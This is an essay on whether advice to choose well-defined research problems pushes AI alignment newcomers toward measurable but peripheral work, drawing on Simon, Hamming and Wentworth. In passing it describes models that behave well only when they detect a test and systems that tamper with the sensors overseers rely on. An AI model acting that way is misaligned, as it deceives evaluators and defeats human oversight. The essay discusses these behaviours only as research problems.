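# The advice to choose well-defined research problems, and the streetlight effect in AI alignment research

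## What the advice says and what the streetlight effect is

Mentors often advise new computer science researchers, especially those in machine learning, to choose well-defined problems, meaning problems where people can agree in advance on what would count as a solution. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, some researchers think this advice does harm. They think it draws newcomers toward questions that are easy to test and away from the questions that will decide whether advanced AI is safe. They call this a streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the missing thing is likely to be.

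### The advice as teachers give it

The advice usually comes as one item in a checklist. A typical list for computer science students has four items: (1) Could we tell whether we had solved the problem? (2) Who would care about a solution, and what would happen without one? (3) Is there any clue to how to solve it, such as a baseline approach, and are the resources available? (4) Is this student in a good position to do it? An older list, which computer scientists credit to George Heilmeier, director of the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, includes a question about the mid-term and final "exams" that will show whether a project is succeeding.

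Only one of the four items concerns a test of success, and importance is another, with equal weight. A student who followed the whole list would drop a testable problem that nobody needs solved. So the critics must be objecting to how people use the list, relying on some items more than others. This is plausible, since a beginner can often find out in an afternoon whether a problem has a clear test, while judging its importance may take years in the field. Teachers have reasons to stress the test, chiefly that it gives beginners quick and honest feedback.

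"Well-defined" also covers several properties that the advice tends to treat as one. A problem may pose a clear question, so that anyone who hears it knows roughly what it is about. It may have an agreed success criterion, which is a test for judging whether a project worked. It may have a metric, which is a success criterion expressed as a number. A question can be clear without having an agreed criterion. Everyone understands "will this house be pleasant to live in?", but the architect and the client may still disagree about the answer after the house is built. A criterion can also be non-numerical, such as whether a proof of a theorem is valid.

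Two problems from AI safety show how far these properties can diverge. In the first, a researcher wants to lower the rate at which a model answers a fixed set of harmful requests. She measures the share of requests for which the model gives real help, changes the training, and runs the same list again. The question is clear, the rate is a metric, and most colleagues would accept a fall in it as success at this task. They might disagree about whether a vague answer counts as help, or about how to treat a model that gets a perfect score by refusing everything, including harmless requests, but they could settle those questions before she starts.

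Now suppose she wants to find out whether a model has goals its developers would reject. This question is also easy to understand, at least in everyday words, but her colleagues have not agreed in advance on what result would count as a yes or a no.

### Where the distinction comes from

The standard treatment of the difference between well-defined and ill-defined problems is *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Simon used the term "well structured" and thought it impossible to define formally, so he called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics. The first is "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution", together with a mechanical procedure for applying it. The second is that the solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every state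 in between. The third is that it can describe the moves that lead from one state to another, and the fourth is that it can express in the same terms anything it may learn along the way. The fifth is that, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the description accurately reflects the laws of nature. The sixth is that all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

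The sense in which mentors speak of a well-defined problem is looser. It keeps Simon's criterion, lets human agreement stand in for the mechanical procedure, and drops most of the rest. An ill-posed problem, in the same loose sense, is a problem whose goal, concepts or test of success are themselves unsettled. (Mathematicians use "ill-posed" for something narrower.)

Simon's main example of an ill structured problem was designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite criterion for a good design. She also cannot list all the possible designs, since the materials alone could include wood, marble, ice or camel's hides. Her drawings and models only partly predict how the real building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, as Simon remarked. On Simon's account, architects still finish houses by breaking the task into parts and letting requirements come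 to mind as they work. Thinking about the house reminds the architect that it needs a heating system, which can be tested by whether it holds 70 degrees indoors at the lowest outdoor temperature she expects. At any given moment she is working on a fairly well structured problem, although the whole job remains ill structured.

Simon observed that people who solve the parts of a problem separately tend to neglect the connections between them. A later decision may undo an earlier one after everyone has forgotten the reasons for it, and some relevant criteria never come to mind. The finished design can then pass all the final tests and still violate a requirement from an earlier stage.

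His treatment of chess is more surprising, since chess looks like a clear example of a well-defined problem. Every position has a best move in principle, but no practical program of the time could compute it. Programmers instead gave their programs an approximate evaluation function, a formula that assigns a number to a position, and had them choose the move with the highest value. A program could find that move and still be far from the move that wins the game, because the function gave a precise value that only roughly tracked the goal of winning. In today's terms, maximising the evaluation function is a proxy task, meaning a measurable task that people choose because they think progress on it indicates progress on a goal they cannot measure directly.

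Simon concluded, conceding a slight exaggeration, that the world contains no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that people formalise until a solver can start work. A newcomer who follows the advice by picking up a ready-made problem therefore also takes on someone else's decisions about what to keep and what to leave out. Simon observed that artificial intelligence researchers usually worked on the idealised problem and discussed only informally how well it approximated the real one, a strategy he thought defensible. The worry about alignment research is largely about that informal discussion, including whether it takes place at all.

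Rittel and Webber (1973) did not share Simon's confidence that ill structured problems would yield to familiar methods. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* divided problems into "tame" ones, which science had developed to handle, and "wicked" ones, including those of social policy. They argued that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good by which to judge a solution. They expected the search for a scientific basis for social policy to fail. Simon, by contrast, saw a continuum from well structured to ill structured problems, with no real boundary between them. The same disagreement applies to the question about a model's goals. If Simon's picture fits, the question can be formalised, but nobody has done it yet. If the question is closer to a wicked problem, part of the difficulty is that people want different things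 from AI systems, and a better test would not remove that part.

### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

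The earliest printing reported in *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013) is from the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, where a man has lost a two-dollar bill and is searching the wrong part of Boston. In an undated Persian version, Nasreddin, the wise fool of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into social science methodology in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search". He was criticising accounts of scientific method that were tidy but explained little about how scientists actually reason, and he thought the same habit spoiled much work in behavioural science.

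Computer scientists tell the story to their students as well. *The drunk and the lamppost*, a page of advice from the University of Cambridge, warns against choosing a research area just because the light is better there. A student may well get both the checklist and this warning from computer scientists. In *Drunken Scientists and unsolvable problems*, a version from the University of California, Irvine, a second scientist hears the drunk's explanation, finds it reasonable and joins in, then a third, and soon hundreds are searching at the spot where "the problem can be defined better". This version is closer to the charge against alignment research than the original is, because each newcomer can take the presence of the others as a sign that this is a sensible place to look.

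The joke has a weakness as an argument, because the drunk knows where he lost his keys and researchers seldom know where the answer is. If the keys could be anywhere, it is reasonable to start under the lamp. The linguist Noam Chomsky has used the story to describe how science works in general, adding that science has no other choice. Anyone who calls a piece of research streetlighting is therefore claiming some knowledge of where the answer lies, which has to come from something other than the joke.

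### Why alignment questions often lack an agreed test

Some alignment research changes how developers train models, some tests models for dangerous behaviour, and some is mathematics or philosophy about what it would mean for a machine to have aims. Interpretability researchers, who make up another large part of the field, try to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. People disagree about what the field includes. *Talent needs in technical AI safety* restricts "technical AI safety" to research that mainly studies the current technological paradigm, and it favours theoretical approaches with a strong foundation in experiment. A commenter objected that theoretical mathematics is technical whether or not it relates to experiment, and that leaving out careful philosophy is an even more important omission.

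A field in this condition is called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, methods and standards of progress. Some problems in such a field can still have tests, as the harmful-request problem does, but people who accept a test's result may disagree about whether it counts as progress.

The question about a model's goals is hard to settle with evidence. Suppose the researcher runs a thousand trials and the model behaves well in all of them. Its goals might be acceptable, but a model with goals its developers would reject could produce the same results if it could tell a trial from real use and had some reason to behave well during trials. A bad result would be more informative, though it might still come from a misread instruction or incompetence. She could try to examine the model's internals instead, but she would need to know what a goal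 looks like there, and colleagues who think of a goal as a pattern in behaviour will not accept the same evidence as colleagues who think of it as an internal mechanism.

A related case appears in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) points out that if a system can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, then in extreme cases a failure becomes undetectable. The question is still a good one, but researchers can't use the usual loop of trying something, seeing it fail and fixing it.

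Progress on the easier problem may not be progress on the harder one. A low rate of harmful answers shows that the model refuses the tested requests under the test conditions. Treating it as evidence about the model's goals requires a further argument, much as a chess programmer has to show that a high evaluation tends to go with winning.

Having a test is also different from being legible, a common term in this debate. A problem or piece of progress is legible if outsiders such as funders, employers and policymakers can easily recognise it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while the problem looks unsolved to them, and illegible if they may well go ahead despite it. He considers legibility a spectrum but uses two classes for convenience. He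 adds that problems obscure to leaders are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and so neglected. One reader replied that legibility might track real importance fairly well, and asked for concrete examples.

Well-defined problems are often legible to outsiders too, since a falling number is easy to show to a funder. But a problem can be legible without being well defined, or the reverse. A minister can understand the worry that an AI system might have bad goals without knowing how to test for it, while a conjecture in the mathematics of learning may have an exact criterion but make sense only to a small group.

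### The claim at issue

The charge against the advice is that when many newcomers follow it, effort in alignment moves toward work that is measurable but peripheral. Work is peripheral if it is away from the core problems, which are the ones a given researcher thinks people must solve for advanced AI to be safe. Researchers disagree about which problems these are.

The charge holds only if newcomers are acting on the advice, and not merely on jobs and grants that might push them the same way without it. The measurable work they choose must also be peripheral, and at least some of them must be capable of useful work on the core problems, since otherwise the field loses little when they go elsewhere. Wentworth thinks most of the field is searching under the streetlight, but says he mostly takes this as given and is not trying to convince those who doubt it. A reviewer of his essay replied that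 much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning the progress expected from a given amount of work. They could agree on exactly how many people work on each problem and still disagree about whether the field has gone wrong, because the count would not establish which problems are core or how much progress anyone would make on them.

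## Why a clear success criterion helps a beginner

Most of a beginner's ideas fail, and a clear success criterion lets her find this out early. Suppose she and her supervisor agree that a new training method should halve a model's error rate on a fixed test. She runs the test, sees that the rate has hardly moved, and still has time to work out why and try something else. After enough rounds, she begins to predict which ideas will fail before she tests them. That ability is a large part of what researchers mean by judgement, and people seem to acquire it mainly by guessing wrong many times and finding out that they were wrong.

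How much a beginner learns depends on how often she finds out whether her work succeeded. In an invented example, two students each work for a year. The first can check her work against a clear criterion every week, so she gets about 50 corrections. The second has a project that can be judged only every six months, so he gets two. Some of her corrections will teach her nothing, but even if that is true of four out of five, she still has ten useful ones.

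However, her 50 corrections are mostly about small matters, such as whether her code worked, whether an experiment could separate two explanations, and whether a change in training had the effect she expected. She may learn no more in a year than he does about whether the whole project was worth doing, because testing the error rate every week does not show whether anyone needed it to be lower. The feedback argument therefore explains how people learn to carry out research much better than it explains how they learn to choose what to research.

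A clear success criterion doesn't guarantee a quick verdict. A mathematician with a conjecture knows what would count as a proof but may wait ten years for one. Someone with only a vague curiosity about a model can send it 50 messages in an afternoon and learn a good deal. When mentors steer beginners toward well-defined problems, they often want them to get results quickly. The criterion matters to these mentors because a quick verdict requires some way to tell success from failure.

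The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (2023) describes one of his early projects in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. In late 2016 and early 2017, he spent a month on a language model with a built-in tree structure because it seemed clear to him that language was tree-shaped. He spent most of that month on implementation problems. He thinks he would have noticed much sooner that the idea was wrong if he had first made up a few small tasks on which a tree structure should help.

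Another of Chan's projects relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to estimate their own uncertainty. Prominent researchers had published impressive results with them, and he took those results on trust. The project failed after several months. A few months later, an engineer at the same lab found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

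In both cases a quick test was possible and Chan didn't run it. He blames the feeling that good ideas are scarce, deference to published papers, and above all the tedium of setting up experiments. So a well-defined problem helps a beginner only if she runs the tests, which may be why mentors repeat this advice so often. Chan doesn't require a numerical result. He counts a detailed formalism as contact with reality if it lets a researcher prove new and non-trivial theorems, because a failed proof can also show her that she is wrong.

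A newcomer reached a similar conclusion after a slow project. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a 2023 AI Safety Camp project that took 453 hours over ten to twelve months and led to a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The newcomer thinks the later months brought no better results, and now recommends publishing many modest reports that each answer a specific question. The two reasons given are faster learning and visibility, though visibility helps a career whether or not the researcher learns anything.

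### The case for metrics in machine learning

Some machine learning researchers make a broader claim about how whole research areas advance. They argued in 2022 that the first step on any new problem is to define a good metric.

Their first reason is that writing down a metric requires reducing the problem to a few main components, which makes it easier to work on. Everyone can then see who did well and who did badly, even if the metric tracks the real goal imperfectly, and groups with quite different methods can compare them on one scale. Small gains also become visible. Nobody would notice an improvement of half a percentage point by reading a model's answers, but if ten groups each find one and the gains add up, the total improvement is five points.

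Defenders of the advice distrust metrics that depend heavily on human ratings. Raters cost far more than an automatic test, and university researchers often need an ethics board's approval to use them. Waiting for raters also slows every round of work, and their opinions vary. These drawbacks matter for alignment research because many of the properties people care about, such as honesty, seem to require human judgement. Researchers can now use a language model as the rater, which is cheaper and faster, but someone still has to check its ratings.

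A researcher without a metric has to rely on colleagues' opinions, which are less dependable than a beginner may expect. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS split their reviewers into two committees and had both review the same tenth of the submitted papers. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5% expected from random decisions. A student who relies on conference reviews to judge her work therefore waits months for rather noisy feedback.

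The same researchers warn against over-theorising, by which they mean treating a problem as mathematics when it needs something else. An engineer who wants a robot to deliver the mail would be making this mistake by starting with differential geometry. Their historical example is computer vision. In the 1980s many able people approached it as applied mathematics, using geometry, probabilistic modelling and optimisation, but they didn't get computers to recognise objects reliably. Statistical learning came back in the 1990s, and deep learning took over in the 2010s, helped by large image collections and far more computing power. The defenders of metrics conclude that researchers can't choose an approach just because they want it to be right.

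They think the lesson applies especially to deep learning, where theory gives limited guidance and people often can't explain why a method worked even after the fact. A researcher at a whiteboard therefore has little hope of predicting which project will succeed, and does better to try many things and measure the results. For a proposal without results, they would look at the researcher's track record, giving young researchers some benefit of the doubt. A beginner has no track record, so on this view a few clear results are worth more to her than to anyone else.

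The vision example supports only part of this. Recognising objects in photographs was already close to a well-defined problem, because a person could label thousands of photographs correctly. The metric let everyone see that one approach was beating another because people already knew the right answers, which nobody does for the question about a model's goals. The history of vision is good evidence that measurement works better than speculation when people can check the answers, but much weaker evidence about problems where they can't.

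### What alignment mentors tell newcomers

At least one interpretability mentor has turned the feedback argument into a timetable. As of September 2025, it had newcomers spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they worked in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looked promising.

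A beginner learns the skills with the fastest feedback first. She finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, and within days whether she can write up a result clearly. It takes weeks to find out whether she was right to drop a project, and months to find out whether a research idea was any good. Taste, the judgement that guides open-ended decisions such as what to work on, therefore comes last. The mentor compares developing it to training a neural network on very few examples.

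In the meantime, the newcomer is advised to rely on other people's research taste by taking a project from a mentor or extending a published paper. One suggested starting point is a paper reporting that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Repeating the work on a different model is fairly easy because she can reuse the data, while looking for a similar direction behind another behaviour is harder. Either way, she starts with a method that has worked at least once and a result to compare with her own.

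A beginner can follow this advice without chasing a number. Some of the short projects start without any hypothesis. She picks an odd behaviour, looks at it from several sides, and asks only whether she is learning something. If she has learned nothing in two hours, she tries another approach. This gives her quick feedback, even though no colleague has agreed in advance on what would count as success. The weakness is that she is judging her own learning, and the same mentor warns that novices tend to become confident in their ideas well before they can tell which ones are bad.

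Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, stresses speed even more. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he says that when he looks for collaborators, getting ideas to work quickly counts for roughly 70% and high-level direction for roughly 10%. He advises them to keep experiments they run often under about 16 hours, so that they can start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and build the next one during the day.

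Perez says he leans toward execution when judging first-time researchers because he has often scoped the project and set the direction himself. He also limits the advice to highly experimental work on language models, and treats choosing a project as a separate matter that the guide doesn't cover. A newcomer who copies the 70% figure without someone like Perez to choose the problem is following only part of his method.

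In an interview about six weeks later, *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Perez describes two ways of choosing projects. Working top-down, he starts from a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices that something seems to work, pursues it, and thinks about its uses along the way. For instance, he knew that people in the field cared about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained or tested, but he had no developed view of how much it mattered. He woke up with an idea for a question, tried it on some models, and found the results interesting enough to write up and show to colleagues.

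He treats slow feedback as a warning sign. An experiment that takes more than a day is a problem, one that takes more than a week is worse, and so is a project that needs a month of preparation before its first result. He allows exceptions for very good ideas, such as the original work on training models from human feedback.

Perez also describes speeding up a project to test whether models would say that they seek power or have other undesirable traits. At first a data company wrote the test questions, with a turnaround of about a week. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write them and ended up with hundreds of tests. This was vastly faster and made the rest of the project much easier. But no number of extra questions could show how closely a model's statements about seeking power match what it would do.

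He cautions that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for beginners unless a mentor gives them a good direction or can check that theirs is well motivated. He also thinks heavy experimentation suits conceptual work less. When researchers are deciding what to demonstrate, as in a project on models with hidden behaviours, more experiments may not help, because they are unsure what would be interesting rather than what would happen. Still, he thinks the bottom-up approach is underrated in alignment, and he has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading criticisms of every direction and come away discouraged.

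A commenter on the interview thought Perez was a poor model for choosing projects. The commenter thought he works forward from whatever seems quick and easy while listening to what other people talk about, and expected this to produce publications that somebody else would have written anyway. Perez accepted that his bottom-up approach was controversial on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and said that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice. He argued that some existing research agendas are promising and short of people to carry them out, and said his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks otherwise. He guessed that he and the commenter disagreed about whether alignment lacks ideas or execution.

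That reply is reasonable, but whether a newcomer should start from quick experiments then depends on whether the existing agendas are any good, and she is badly placed to know. If she relies on a mentor to judge the agendas, the quality of her first projects depends heavily on the mentor's view of the field.

The emphasis on quick tests was also a response to the newcomers Chan was meeting. In a December 2024 review of his own post, he recalled that the typical newcomer he met in 2022 had read a few machine learning papers and a moderate amount of forum writing, and was trying to combine several recent ideas into one ambitious project. He still thought the advice was right, and would have added that small concrete results keep people motivated. But he would no longer recommend the post, partly because others had since written the same thing and partly because alignment researchers had become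 much more empirical. If he is right about that shift, newcomers today are less likely to need this advice.

Chan's advice from April 2026 is mostly about how to treat results. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), he says that he most often tells them to do quick sanity checks, and that he also regularly tells them to say precisely what they mean and to ask "why" one more time. He adds that people can take each of these too far. *Common advice #3* (2026) suggests about two rounds of "why" for a blog post and three for the core ideas of a paper that the researcher hopes to build on. A student can follow all of this and still be working on a problem that doesn't matter, but asking why a number went up is a good way to avoid being satisfied just because it did.

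### Asking for importance as well

Several of the people who recommend clear problems and quick feedback put importance first. Dane Sherburn drew on his time in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, for *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023). He first asks whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. He then asks whether he can explain the research question in a few sentences. Further down the list, he asks whether he will get feedback within the first week, or even the first day, and how easily he could leave the project if it isn't working.

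His third test, which connects the first two, is to imagine the possible results and ask whether any of them would change his mind. A project with a clear criterion can still fail this test if he already knows roughly what number it will produce.

A believable story is harder to produce than a short statement of the question, and one reader of the list asked for an example of such a story. As with the checklist for computer science students, a beginner may rely on the items she can answer quickly.

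John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) in 2017 for newcomers to machine learning in general. He considers the choice of problem even more important than technical skill. He distinguishes idea-driven research, where a researcher reads a paper and thinks of a way to improve on it, from goal-driven research, where the researcher picks something AI can't yet do and works toward it. He recommends goal-driven research for most people, because people who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas, while a goal of their own leads them to questions that others aren't asking.

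He thinks some very able and hard-working people fail to do great research mainly because they work on unimportant problems, and he often sees sensible-looking projects that could only ever improve some metric slightly. He does value small improvements when they serve a larger aim. The 2012 paper that transformed image recognition, for example, contained no radically new component and got its result by combining many modest ones.

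Even so, Schulman wants beginners to spend a lot of time reimplementing published work, because knowing what performance to expect gives them quicker feedback. His own goals were also well defined. One was to get a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch, and anyone could see whether it ran. A clear test is evidently compatible with ambition, and the projects he warns against would be unambitious with or without one. But he also warns against taking a goal too literally. There was probably some dull way to make the robot run using tricks that would be of no use elsewhere, so he restricted himself to methods that seemed general. Seeing whether the robot ran didn't test for generality, so he had to keep that requirement in mind himself.

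Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, is often quoted in support of choosing important problems. Hamming (1986), in *You and Your Research*, a talk to research staff, complained that the average scientist does safe, routine work on problems he doesn't believe are important. Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them, until they no longer welcomed him at the table.

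Richard Hamming called a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for lack of such an attack, although success at any of them would have had enormous consequences. Taken alone, this definition favours starting with problems that researchers have some idea how to approach. An alignment researcher could accept that a question about AI goals matters more than any other and still decline to work on it this year.

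But a researcher may have an attack without a success criterion, because they can see a promising first move on a question without knowing what a final answer would look like. Hamming also did not think that people should forget the problems they couldn't yet attack. He said that most great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. This takes some effort, since a person must already have thought about a hard problem to recognise an idea that bears on it.

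According to *How to do research*, a summary of talks by Hamming and the computer vision researcher Vladlen Koltun, someone who takes up a problem too early lacks the tools, while someone who takes it up too late can make only incremental improvements. Problems that already have a benchmark and many people working on them are more likely to be ones a beginner reaches too late. They may be good for learning but offer little chance to make a difference, which is the main reason to treat them as a first stage.

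### Whether the second stage arrives

The natural compromise is to start with scoped projects and move to harder questions later. This fits the feedback argument well, since the early projects give fast feedback on skills that the later ones need. But scoped projects give little practice in choosing problems, so a student could improve at them for years without becoming any readier for the harder questions.

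Mentors offer some ways to practise choosing problems. The exercises in *Research Taste Exercises*, on the website of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, include writing down a list of ideas and having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. The ratings are a quick substitute for testing the ideas properly, which often takes months. Another exercise is to watch what happens when other people try ideas that the student has also had. She will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she can pursue, so this lets her learn how some of the others turn out with little effort. The interpretability timetable recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it, and studying the cases where the prediction was wrong.

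The student in the illustration could get 20 corrections about problem choice in an afternoon from her list of 20 ideas, while her projects might have given her one or two in a year. But the mentor's rating is a proxy for how good a problem is, so she learns to predict the mentor. In a settled field, that may be nearly the same as learning which problems are good. Senior alignment researchers disagree about which problems are core, though, so two students could do the exercise equally well with different mentors and develop opposite tastes in problems.

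The second stage also needs time and freedom. Hamming set aside Friday afternoons, which he estimated as 10% of his time, for what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science. He had noticed that he spent all week working on something other than what he believed was important. He admitted that people may have no control over which problems they work on when they start out, and said that moderate success brings some choice but never complete choice. An early-career researcher on a short grant may struggle to justify even one afternoon a week.

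A few mentors describe moving from someone else's problem to their own. Schulman spent the first half of his doctorate on robots that handle rope and cloth, using his own approach to a goal his adviser had set for the lab. In the second half he chose his own goal, which was to make a robot run. When another team did strikingly well on Atari games with a different method, many researchers rushed to improve that method. Schulman had already decided that it didn't suit his problem, so he carried on with his own work, which led to his best-known algorithms. Both of his problems had a visible test of success, though, so his story doesn't show a researcher moving on to an ill-posed problem.

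Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, comes closer to describing that change. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he tells people to start with work that gives fast feedback. He says that after a good deal of experience, they may feel confused or frustrated and wonder why everyone else is missing the point. That feeling could lead someone to a question the field has not yet formulated. However, a few top researchers who read his draft told him they had never had it.

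All these accounts come from people who did well, so nobody can tell from them how many others stayed with scoped projects. To find out, someone would have to follow a group of newcomers for perhaps five years and record what they worked on, who chose it and why they changed. It would also help to know how many of those who stayed had wanted to leave.

Two researchers' experiences give some idea of how people get stuck. Dave McCall, one of Hamming's chemists, told Hamming that the question about important problems had bothered him all summer, but that he had not changed his research. He thought the summer had been well spent, and soon became head of his department. The AI researcher Jason Wei recalls in *Practicing AI research* that when he started out, his goal was to get as many conference acceptances as possible. He considers this a fine goal for someone applying to doctoral programmes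 or looking for a job, but he says he pursued it too hard, and he blames it for some incremental work he did in 2021.

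## How choosing measurable problems can shift a whole field

A field can move toward measurable work without anyone deciding that it should, if people with visible results tend to stay and people without them tend to leave. This is Wentworth's central explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) for why, in his view, most alignment researchers are looking under the streetlight. He doesn't argue there that they are, because he says that answering every researcher's reasons for thinking otherwise would take hundreds of pages. Instead, he links to earlier essays and asks people to have that argument elsewhere. He also apologises for speculating about what goes on in other researchers' heads. The essay therefore explains how the field could have shifted this way but gives little evidence that it did.

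### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth imagines two alignment researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each spends a few months on a project, perhaps through MATS or on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, and Bob on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find mistakes. By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. In other versions of the story, she carries on until she burns out, or her funders notice that she has produced nothing and stop paying her. Bob has a few small but tangible outputs and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep supporting him.

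Everyone in this story behaves fairly sensibly. Alice is right that she isn't making progress, and the funders are right that Bob has produced something. They would like to know how much his work helps humanity survive, but that is very hard to measure, so they judge by what they can see. If the same thing happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

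Wentworth grants that the easy problems could be the right ones, but that is a separate argument. He thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter, though the selection model doesn't depend on that opinion. One commenter thought he was far too confident about both projects, since no theoretical result rules out either approach. The commenter added that people often give up on a method at the first apparent hurdle. If Alice did that, the field lost something when she left, and neither she nor her funders would know.

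Wentworth's model is about easy problems, but the well-defined problems that the advice recommends can be hard. A mathematician working on a hard conjecture knows exactly what would count as success and could still leave the field for lack of results, as Alice does. The model is relevant to the advice mainly because the well-defined problems that mentors give to beginners tend to produce results quickly.

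### An invented example

The effect can be large even when the yearly differences look unremarkable. As a made-up example, suppose 50 newcomers start on a core problem and 50 on a measurable problem that isn't core. In any year, 10% of the people on the core problem have visible output, compared with 70% of the people on the measurable one. Of those with visible output, 80% stay for another year, compared with 30% of those without it.

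The proportion of each group that stays for another year is then:

- Core problem: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.30) = 0.35
- Measurable problem: (0.70 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.65

After three years, about 2 of the first 50 remain (50 × 0.35³) and about 14 of the second 50 (50 × 0.65³). The core problem's share has fallen from 50% to about 13.5%. If advice had persuaded more newcomers to begin on the measurable problem, making the starting split 20 to 80, the share would be just below 4% after three years. The table shows these two cases and some variations.

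| Starting numbers (core : measurable) | What is different | Left on core problem after three years | Left on measurable problem | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | Nothing | 2.1 | 13.7 | 13.5% |
| 20 : 80 | Advice changes the first choice | 0.9 | 22.0 | 3.8% |
| 50 : 50 | 60% of those without output stay, instead of 30% | 11.9 | 20.3 | 37% |
| 20 : 80 | Both of these changes | 4.8 | 32.4 | 12.8% |
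| 50 : 50 | People who give up on the core problem switch to the measurable one | 2.1 | 38.8 | 5.2% |
| 50 : 200 | The measurable problem attracts 150 extra people to the field | 2.1 | 54.9 | 3.8% |

The share of core researchers falls because only 10% of them have visible output, compared with 70% of researchers on measurable problems, and because only 30% of researchers without visible output stay each year, compared with 80% of those with it. If either gap closed completely, the share would stay at 50%. Otherwise, the ratio of core researchers to measurable ones is multiplied each year by 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. If the advice also leads fewer researchers to start on core problems, the ratio begins lower and the yearly losses reduce it further.

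This calculation doesn't include how important each problem is. The same number of people would stay and leave if everyone's safety depended on the measurable problem instead, so a falling share alone doesn't show that the field has gone wrong.

The same share can also correspond to very different numbers of people. The second and last rows of the table both end at 3.8%, but the last has about two and a half times as many people left on the core problem, because nobody was diverted from it. If advice to pick well-defined problems mostly brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of alignment, the core problem's share can fall sharply even if it loses no researchers.

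A real field also takes in new people every year. If 50 newcomers of each kind arrived annually under the original assumptions, the core problem's share of the field would eventually settle at about 35%, a much smaller shift. But its share would be about 8% among people who had stayed at least three years, who are likely to mentor newcomers, review papers and advise funders.

The example probably exaggerates the later losses, because it assumes everyone in a group is equally likely to stay. Someone who has spent two years on a core problem without visible output is likely to be unusually committed or to have unusually patient funders, so their chance of staying a third year should be higher than 35%.

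### Turning back from a blank wall

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he also sees individual newcomers drift toward easier questions before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that sensor tampering makes the problem hard, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on accurate sensors at all. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within a few seconds she realizes she has no idea where to begin, and she reflexively goes back to something easier. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he calls this "flinching away".

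Carol chooses the easier problem first and finds reasons afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that solving the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful. She could easily use a mentor's advice to choose a well-defined problem as another justification.

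Unlike Alice, Carol stays in technical alignment research but switches to a different problem. In the invented example, if everyone who gave up on the core problem moved to the measurable one, the core problem's share of researchers would fall to about 5%. About 41 of the original 100 would still be in the field, compared with about 16 if nobody switched, so the field would look healthier to a funder who only counted researchers.

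The evidence for the flinch is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. He says they apparently made the first of Carol's moves very reliably, adding an assumption and then declaring the level impossible without it. However, a player who calls a level impossible is certainly wrong, because the designer guarantees a solution. Carol has no such guarantee, and her simplifying assumption might be a good one.

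A commenter who teaches people how to think described deliberately bringing students to this sort of blank wall. The students usually go quiet, and the commenter thinks that is when they start doing real mental work. Evidently at least some people stay at the wall for a while, although having a teacher with them helps.

Another commenter asked whether the flinch happens at all. In their experience, people in the field gain approval by pointing out an important new difficulty, such as sensor tampering, or by giving a new argument that a problem is hard. Carol would then have had a good social reason to stay with her discovery and write it up. This seems right, but she could win approval for describing the difficulty and still go back to an easier problem the next week.

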